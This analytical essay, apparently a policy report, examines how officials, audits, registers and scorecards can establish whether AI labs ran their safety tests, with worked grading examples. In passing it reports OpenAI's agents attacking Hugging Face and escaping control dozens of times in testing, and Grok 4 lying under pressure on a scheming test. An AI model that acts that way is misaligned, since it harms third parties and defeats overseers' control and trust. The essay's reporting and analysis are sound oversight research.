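In China, labs also report mainly to officials. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service offered to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, set out how to do the assessment, and a national standard has since replaced it.

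The 2024 standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Most of them concern content, such as material that violates "core socialist values", discriminates against people or infringes their rights. In one test, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In another, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. Nothing comparable exists for biological weapons or loss of control, and no binding national rule covers either risk.

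The regulator publishes the names of services that have completed the process. The developer of a listed service very probably ran content tests, even if it never published the results. This may be true of some of the 813 Chinese releases for which SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure. The filing does not show whether the developer tested for anything more dangerous. It also applies to the public service, so a model that people download and run themselves may differ from the one the developer assessed.

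| Law | Who is covered | In force | Who receives the results | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 | The public; a state office for internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | 1 January 2027 | The public; a state office for internal use | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
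| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | The AI Office; the public only where necessary | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| China, Interim Measures | Public services that could influence opinion | 15 August 2023 | The regulator | Warnings, corrections or suspension, and fines under other laws |

### Powers to inspect

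A filing contains what the lab chose to include, so officials need people who were there or the lab's own records to find a test the lab left out, or to learn that a test it claimed never took place.

#### Protected staff

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, who are most likely to know whether the lab ran its evaluations. A developer may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's transparency rules. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

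These protections in SB 53 apply to reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can deal with the problem. They do not list journalists or outside evaluators, so they would not obviously have covered the two former OpenAI employees who blame their dismissal on how they communicated with outside evaluators. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the dismissals show the risks of leaving labs to supervise themselves.

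New York's amended act has no whistleblower section. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about employees' disclosures. The report could show that staff at some lab reported skipped tests, but not which lab.

#### California's case against OpenAI

Officials can also compel a lab to answer questions. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation. Around the end of September, he served the company with a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment (quoted in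 Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, and no court has ruled on either claim.

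California Attorney General Rob Bonta and OpenAI disagree about how much the company has handed over. In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times (Myrow (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). It also says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Bonta argues that the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

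If Bonta is right, even a state with subpoena power can struggle to find out what happened in a lab's tests. A lawsuit can uncover more, because each side has to give the other relevant documents in discovery. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could produce a fuller account. Myrow adds that the public may never see it if the parties settle before trial.

So far the case has produced evidence about how OpenAI conducted its tests, but hardly any about whether it completed the evaluations it had promised before each release. Bonta also opened his investigation because of an attack, and prosecutors have less reason to investigate a lab that quietly skips its tests but has no visible accident.

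#### Other investigations

Other officials are asking for similar records. On 3 August fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, and on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena. One of its sixteen requests is for the names of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern (The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*). Those people could be excellent witnesses if a safety test was skipped. The fifteen states had asked OpenAI not to punish protected whistleblowing, but some staff may still keep quiet in future if raising a concern puts their name in a state's files.

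The same letter asked OpenAI to stop internal evaluations that prompt models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" until it can show that it runs them safely. A lab that complied would have no new results from its hardest hacking tests, and its silence would mean that it had not tested because the attorneys general had asked it to stop. Legal pressure of this kind discourages testing more directly than the disclosure duties that economists have studied.

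The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating the whole industry, as an FTC official confirmed to Reuters at the end of September 2026. The inquiry could eventually matter more for labs that have had no public accident. Myrow notes that such investigations can take years, and this one has not yet produced public findings about any lab's tests.

Private groups have fewer options. SB 53 doesn't let them sue a lab for failing to comply, as the National Law Review explains, though an employee can sue over retaliation. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a non-profit law group sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September over the Hugging Face attack. That case could also lead to discovery.

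Legislators can question companies and officials in public. In May 2024 the British House of Commons' science committee reported concerns that the country's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, had been unable to test some developers' models before release. It asked the next government to list the models the institute had tested, summarize the findings, and name any developer that had refused access. The list would have helped readers tell whether the institute had tested a model without publishing the results. But a committee can only recommend publication, and the institute has continued to publish selectively.

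#### Audits

An auditor with a legal mandate could compare a lab's promises with its records every year, without waiting for an accident. New York nearly required such audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes annual independent audits with published reports, but the amended text of the act has no such section. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, so there are no results yet.

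The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI has proposed a federal framework based on state laws including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* finds that labs' own frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. An audit will help establish whether tests are missing only if the auditor reads the logs of individual evaluations. An auditor who only checks that the lab has a testing policy and that a manager signed it will learn little more than SaferAI can from the published framework.

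### What drug regulators' files revealed

Researchers have measured the same problem in medicine. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) covers 12 antidepressants that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1987 and 2004. Before a company runs trials to get a drug approved for sale in the United States, it must tell the FDA what outcome it will measure and how it will analyse the data. It must later submit the results, good or bad. The FDA's files therefore contained a nearly complete list of the trials these companies had run to win approval.

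The researchers found 74 studies in the files, covering 12,564 patients. They recorded the FDA's judgment of each result, then searched the medical literature for an article matching each study and asked the companies about those without one.

| FDA's judgment | Studies | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
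| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The journals contained 51 studies, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. Of the studies in the FDA's files, 51% were positive. The published articles made the drugs look 32% more effective on average than the full data did, with the exaggeration ranging from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

Companies did not publish 1 of the 38 positive studies (3%) and 22 of the 36 studies with negative or questionable results (61%). Of the 23 unpublished studies, 22 therefore had negative or questionable results, as economic theories of disclosure predict when everyone has run the test. An AI lab may not have run the test, so these proportions shouldn't be applied to AI.

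AI evaluators can borrow the method of Turner and colleagues, who could count the missing studies because someone outside the companies had a list that did not depend on publication. SemiAnalysis had no such list for its 857 Chinese releases, so it could count missing publications but not missing tests.

The antidepressant study also found 11 cases in which the company had published an article that conveyed a better result than the FDA had seen, often because the authors emphasized a different outcome from the one chosen in advance. A count of missing reports would have overlooked this problem. A safety report could mislead in the same way if a lab ran ten versions of a test and described only the most reassuring one.

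### A register of planned safety tests

Medicine has public registers of clinical trials. In 2005, leading journals began refusing articles on trials that had not been registered before they enrolled patients, and a 2007 US law required companies to register many trials and post the results. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report and found that only 41% had met the one-year deadline and 64% had reported at all. Because the trials were on the register, the researchers could calculate those percentages and name the sponsors responsible.

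A register for AI could work in much the same way. Before a lab starts the final evaluations of a model, it would register each one, listing the risk it covers, the model version, the planned elicitation, the result that would cause concern and any outside evaluator. The register would add a date that the lab could not change. The lab would later record whether it had finished, changed or cancelled each evaluation and where the results were, even if it kept the results private.

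Suppose a lab registers twelve evaluations, marks ten as complete and publishes six. Outsiders could see from the register that four evaluations were completed but left out of the safety report, and that two were never finished. Today they see only the six in the report. If registration were compulsory, they could also presume that any test missing from the register had not been run, unless the lab had broken the rule.

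Clinical trials are slow and expensive, though, while a lab can repeat an automated test hundreds of times as it trains a model, so registering every run would be impractical. A lab might also run a test informally, see the result, and register only the tests it expected to pass. Limiting the register to the evaluations that a lab uses to decide on release would make it manageable, but someone would still need to check the entries against the lab's logs occasionally. Labs would probably object that the entries could reveal an unreleased model. Sealing each entry until release day would address most of that concern, and the entry for a virology test doesn't need to contain the questions.

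Existing proposals cover parts of this. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) calls for a government register of models, which would show what exists but need not list every planned test. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argues that researchers who work on language technology should register their studies in advance, as some psychologists do, but its proposal is voluntary and is for academic research. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies four measures common to American and international rules for frontier models, and a register of planned tests is not among them. The four are a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

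Reporting standards would improve the reports that labs do publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) lists what a lab should disclose about each chemical or biological evaluation, including how the testers elicited the model's abilities and how its score compares with that of humans. If a lab left an item blank, readers would at least see the gap. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. That body could adopt such a standard, or a register, without waiting for legislation.

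*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. At the highest, auditors verify a company's claims continuously, using methods designed to work even if the company tries to deceive them. A lab could pass a low-level audit after showing the auditor a selection of its tests. To establish that a particular test never took place, an auditor would need access to records the lab had not selected.

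## Grading testing and disclosure separately, with worked examples

Most people who have to judge a lab will never see its internal records, so they need a way to write down what they know without guessing at the rest. As the scorecards show, a single grade can't do this. It is better to grade what the lab disclosed, which anyone can check, and keep a separate entry for what it tested.

### A procedure for grading a lab

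1. Choose the items before reading the lab's documents, so that the lab doesn't decide what counts. The examples below use six: the Future of Life Institute's five areas of risk (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming, and manipulation) and outside testing before release.
2. Mark each item "shown done", "shown not done" or "unknown".
3. Name the source for each mark and the date of the test. If the lab gives no date, write "undated", because the date of the report is no substitute.
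4. Grade disclosure on public documents alone, by counting the items on which the lab has given a specific answer. "We did not test this" counts as an answer.
5. Give testing a range, from the worst case to the best case that the evidence allows, and then a probability with its assumptions.
6. State what evidence would change the entry.

A grade of "shown done" requires a specific claim about a particular model and risk, from the lab or someone in a position to know. Hendrycks's statement that xAI had run dangerous capability evaluations does not qualify because he named no test, but it can still raise the probability that xAI tested.

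"Shown not done" needs evidence too, such as an admission by the lab. A lab's silence is enough only for a practice it could hardly keep secret. One example is a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find faults in a model, because outsiders can't join a program they haven't heard of. The Future of Life Institute found none at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral, so these companies very probably don't have one. They could still have a private program, as Anthropic does.

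### The arithmetic of missing items

Suppose an evaluator scores a lab's testing on six items, each from 0 (no test) to 4 (a thorough test). The lab has published enough to earn a 3 on one item and a 2 on another. Nobody outside the lab knows anything about the other four.

- Zero-filling gives (3 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 0.83.
- Dropping the unknown items gives (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5.
- If all four unknown items deserved a 4, the average would be (3 + 2 + 16) / 6 = 3.5.

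The same evidence can therefore make the lab look negligent or fairly good. Without further assumptions, the evaluator can conclude only that the true average lies between 0.83 and 3.5.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the general rule behind this calculation. Put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and let a be the average of the known scores and m the share that is missing. Then:

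(1 − m) × a ≤ true average ≤ (1 − m) × a + m

The width of the range is m, the share of missing data. Here four of six items are missing, so the range covers two thirds of the scale. Adding labs with the same share of missing items would not narrow the range, because each would add missing items of its own.

Dropping the unknown items assumes that they would score the same on average as the known ones, which statisticians call "missing at random". Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment. It is especially doubtful when a lab chooses what to publish, because economic theories of disclosure predict that the withheld results will be worse. Scoring the unknown items as zero makes an even stronger assumption, that every one of them deserves the lowest possible mark.

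The main objection to reporting the full range is that it is often too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, and Cochran later played it down for this reason. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) raises the same problem with worst-case ranges for the effect of a treatment, which often include zero and so don't show whether the treatment helps or harms. An evaluator of AI labs would face this problem too. They couldn't tell whether a lab that publishes everything and earns a 2 on every item should rank above or below the lab in the example.

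The objection is fair, but a narrower range has to come from more evidence or stronger assumptions, and Manski warns that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions get stronger. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions to an analysis and reporting how much each one narrows the range. For the lab in the example, this might look as follows:

| Evidence or assumption added | Range |
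|---|---|
| None | 0.83 to 3.5 |
| An outside evaluator confirms that the lab ran one of the four missing tests, so that item scores at least 1 | 1.0 to 3.5 |
| The four unknown items score no better on average than the two known ones | 1.0 to 2.5 |

A reader who doubts the last assumption can stop at the second row. Given only a single score of 0.83 or 2.5, the reader wouldn't know the assumption had been made.

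### How environmental ratings treat silence

Organisations that rate companies on their environmental record have faced this problem for years. CDP, a non-profit, asks companies to fill in questionnaires on climate change, forests and water, and scores the answers from A to D-. It used to give an F to companies that didn't respond or gave too little information. In 2022 more than 29,500 companies received an F, while just over 330 made the A list, according to Insurance Journal's *‘Far Too Many’ Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows* (2022).

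CDP's 2024 guidance explained that an F was "not a reflection of a company's environmental stewardship", but a reader who sees an F next to a company's name is unlikely to look that up. For its 2025 scores, CDP marks such companies "Did not disclose", which is outside the scale from A to D-. FLI could do the same for labs with no published assessments. Its F for Risk Assessment currently means that serious harm is "uncontrolled", a much stronger claim than that a company disclosed nothing.

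CDP's other grades still combine disclosure and practice. A D measures how complete a company's answers are, a C measures its awareness of its environmental effects, a B measures how it manages them, and an A measures best practice. A company must clear each level before reaching the next, so one with excellent practices but incomplete answers can still get a D. CDP says its scores reflect the quality and maturity of disclosure rather than absolute environmental performance.

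This kind of scoring can also reward paperwork. BSI, which advises companies on their responses, notes that companies earn many of CDP's disclosure points just for filling in the applicable fields. Answering "unknown" can cap a company's score, so BSI recommends giving an estimate with a clear method instead. An estimate may be reasonable for carbon emissions, but an AI lab that doesn't know whether its model can help make a weapon should say so. The disclosure grade proposed here therefore gives the same credit for saying "we did not test this" as for reporting a test result.

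Some raters change what they reward as reporting improves. S&P Global's *How to access and interpret your CSA results* explains that a question in its sustainability assessment may start as "pure disclosure scoring" and also count performance once enough data exist. AI scorecards could do this item by item. For example, most large American labs now publish results from their biology tests, so an evaluator could start judging the quality of those tests while still scoring AI research questions only on whether the lab answers.

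### Grok 4 in July 2025

On 10 July 2025, the day after xAI launched Grok 4, all six items were unknown. xAI scored 0 out of 6 on disclosure, but its testing score could have been anywhere from 0 to 6.

The starting probability that xAI did the testing is 39%, taken from the invented Lab A when its report is missing. Hendrycks's denial should raise this, though his role as an adviser to xAI limits how far. An assumed likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds of testing from 0.63 to about 1.9, which is a probability of 65%.

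The 65% is the probability that xAI ran at least one dangerous capability evaluation, not that it tested the model well. It depends heavily on its inputs. A ratio of 1.5 would give 49%, and a ratio of 10 would give 86%. A reader who thought before the launch that xAI was 50% likely to test would start from 14% and end at 32%. A reader who thought xAI published as rarely as Lab B would start from 79% and end at 92%. The entry should therefore give the assumptions along with the 65%.

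The model card that xAI published on 20 August changed most of the entries:

| Item | 10 July | 20 August | Evidence in the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Unknown | Shown done | 87% on biology questions and 83% on chemistry questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge |
| Cyberattacks | Unknown | Shown done | 79% on WMDP's hacking questions; 43% of practical challenges solved |
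| Automated AI research | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Scheming | Unknown | Shown done, in part | Lied in 43% of cases on a test that puts the model under pressure to do so |
| Manipulation | Unknown | Shown done | Won 12% of persuasion games against a version of Grok 3 Mini |
| Outside testing | Unknown | Shown done, for hacking only | xAI's statement; tester not named |

xAI's disclosure rose from 0 to 5 out of 6. Some of these tests are narrow. The persuasion games, for example, show how well Grok 4 can trick a smaller AI model, which may be a poor guide to how well it can manipulate people. If the list had included nuclear weapons, which xAI said it had not tested for, the entry would be "shown not done", and xAI would get credit for disclosing it.

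By 20 August, xAI had tested five or six of the items. The card gives no test dates, so xAI could have tested anywhere from none to all six before the release, and the 65% estimate should hardly change. If the likelihood ratio for the card is between 0.8 and 1.2, the estimate stays between 60% and 69%.

Dated logs from xAI would settle most of these entries. The UK's AI Security Institute, which the first version of the card named as the outside tester, could also help by saying when it received the model. Readers would then know whether at least one test came before the launch.

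### Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral in mid-2026

In FLI's summer 2026 index, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F for Risk Assessment. Separate entries, based on the evidence that the Future of Life Institute had collected by 3 June, show how much the three cases differ:

| | Z.ai, GLM-5 | DeepSeek, V4 | Mistral, Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Shown not done, according to the company | Unknown | Unknown |
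| Cyberattacks | Shown done, but thin and undated | Unknown | Unknown |
| The other four areas of risk | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Disclosure | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Items tested | 1 to 5 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 6 |
| What would change the entry | Details of its final safety evaluations | A safety report on V4 | The evaluations in any report it sent to the EU's AI Office |

The cyberattack entry for Z.ai is debatable. It rests on the company's score on CyberGym, a software-vulnerability benchmark, and FLI did not count that score as risk assessment. Yet FLI listed the same benchmark among Anthropic's cyber evaluations for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic used its result to assess risk, while Z.ai seems to have presented its own as a measure of ability, but both scores are evidence of what the models can do. A reader who prefers FLI's view can change this entry to "unknown", which makes Z.ai's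 range 0 to 5.

Z.ai's best case is lower than DeepSeek's or Mistral's only because Z.ai admitted that it had commissioned no outside tests. Ranking labs by best case would penalize Z.ai for answering. The disclosure grade credits Z.ai for the answer, and the testing entry still records that no outsider tested the model.

None of the three labs has published anything about biological weapons tests on these models, so a probability is most useful there. Suppose each lab starts with a 50% chance of having run such tests. All three publish little about their testing, so the missing results lower this only to 49%. Press reports in 2025 described unpublished "frontier risk" tests at DeepSeek, but they came before V4, so a likelihood ratio of 1.5 seems generous enough, which gives 59%. Mistral signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, which requires evaluations for the most capable models, but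 it had already broken its promise to publish a safety framework. Z.ai apparently ran some final safety evaluations on GLM-5, but these may have covered only the content tests that China requires. A ratio of 1.2 each for Mistral and Z.ai gives 53%.

A starting point of 20% would give 22% for Mistral and Z.ai and 26% for DeepSeek. The starting point affects these results far more than anything the companies have disclosed. The differences are too small to justify ranking the three, and "unknown" remains the best short description of their biology testing.

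### The dispute over penalising silence

Some evaluators would rather give a silent lab a zero for testing until it shows otherwise. Their main argument is that outsiders can't rely on what they can't check. A hospital choosing a model gets little reassurance from a test it has never seen, however good the test was. A lab that has run the tests could also fix the problem easily, by answering all six items, with dates and results, in a document of a few pages.

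Leniency about unknown items can also reward a lab for hiding poor results. Suppose the lab with marks of 3 and 2 has a third, unpublished result that deserves a 1. If the evaluator drops unknown items, publishing this result lowers the lab's average from 2.5 to 2.0. With zero-filling, publishing it raises the average from 0.83 to 1.0.

Critics can create a similar incentive without meaning to. Just after Grok 4 launched, Stein-Perlman wrote that he published very little criticism of xAI and Meta because there was much less to write about than at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He thought there was less to write about because the two companies did less on safety, which made them worse. A lab that publishes 190 pages gives critics far more to find fault with than a lab that publishes nothing, which may get one complaint and then be forgotten.

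Giving a lab a zero for testing because it published no results amounts to claiming that it did no tests, which is false if it tested in private. For example, Stein-Perlman's post said that, as he understood it, xAI had run no dangerous capability evaluations on Grok 4, but the public evidence showed only that xAI had published none. A zero also gives a lab that never intends to publish no incentive to test, because its grade will be the same either way.

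Zero-filling also favors companies with large publishing teams. A small lab may have enough staff to run its tests but nobody to write a long report. Zero-filling can also reward superficial tests. In the example, a lab that publishes four superficial tests, each worth a 1, raises its average from 0.83 to 1.5. If it instead improves its best test from a 3 to a 4, the average rises only to 1.0.

Readers can examine a misleading safety report and see that the tests were weak, which they can't do when nobody has described the tests. Still, some critics argue that published evaluations can work as propaganda, and it is possible that a lab that publishes nothing does less harm than one that publishes false reassurance.

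Most arguments for a penalty are about disclosure, so the penalty should go in the disclosure grade. An evaluator can make that grade as harsh as they like, or refuse to recommend a lab that publishes nothing, without claiming that the lab skipped its tests. A disclosure grade that counts answers also helps small labs, because they can earn full marks with a short table. The temptation to publish thin tests remains, but the testing entry will show how thin they are.

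Many readers want a single ranking. If a scorecard has to provide one, it should rank labs on disclosure, which graders can establish for every lab, and show the testing entry beside each name. Averaging the two grades would again conflate missing documentation with missing testing.

### Verdicts for a buyer, a regulator and a researcher

A buyer has to decide even when the evidence is poor. Suppose a company can adopt a silent lab's model, buy a well-documented rival, or ask the silent lab to show its results in confidence. The invented values below assume that asking lowers the value of the outcome by 2 and reveals whether the lab tested the model. The buyer then adopts the model if the lab tested it and buys the rival if not.

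| Choice | Value if the lab tested | Value if it did not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the silent lab's model | 10 | −30 | 36 |
| Buy the documented rival | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Ask for the results first | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Regret is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded. For example, if the lab did not test, adopting its model yields −30 when the rival would have yielded 6, so the regret is 36. When the evidence can't support a probability, Manski recommends choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is asking.

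A buyer who trusts an estimate of the chance that the lab tested can instead compare the average value of each choice. With these numbers, the buyer should buy the rival if that chance is below 50%, ask for the results if it is between 50% and about 94%, and adopt the model only above that. For Grok 4 in July 2025, Hendrycks's denial would have raised the chance from 39% to 65%, moving the buyer from buying the rival to asking xAI for its results. A suitable verdict for a buyer is "no testing we can rely on; ask for the results or choose another model."

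A regulator can often check what a lab did instead of estimating it. Public records show whether the lab published a required report on time, and a late report can break the law even if the testing was excellent. A missing report doesn't justify accusing the lab of skipping tests, but it is a good reason to demand the test records. The regulator's verdict could be "report missing; dated test records requested."

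A researcher should keep "unknown" as a separate value in the data and publish the full range of possible rates, so that others can apply their own assumptions. The entries for Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral cover 18 items. The evidence shows that one was done and one was not, and the other 16 are unknown. Counting the unknowns as not done would give a testing rate of 6%, and dropping them would give 50%. The evidence is compatible with any rate from 6% to 94%.
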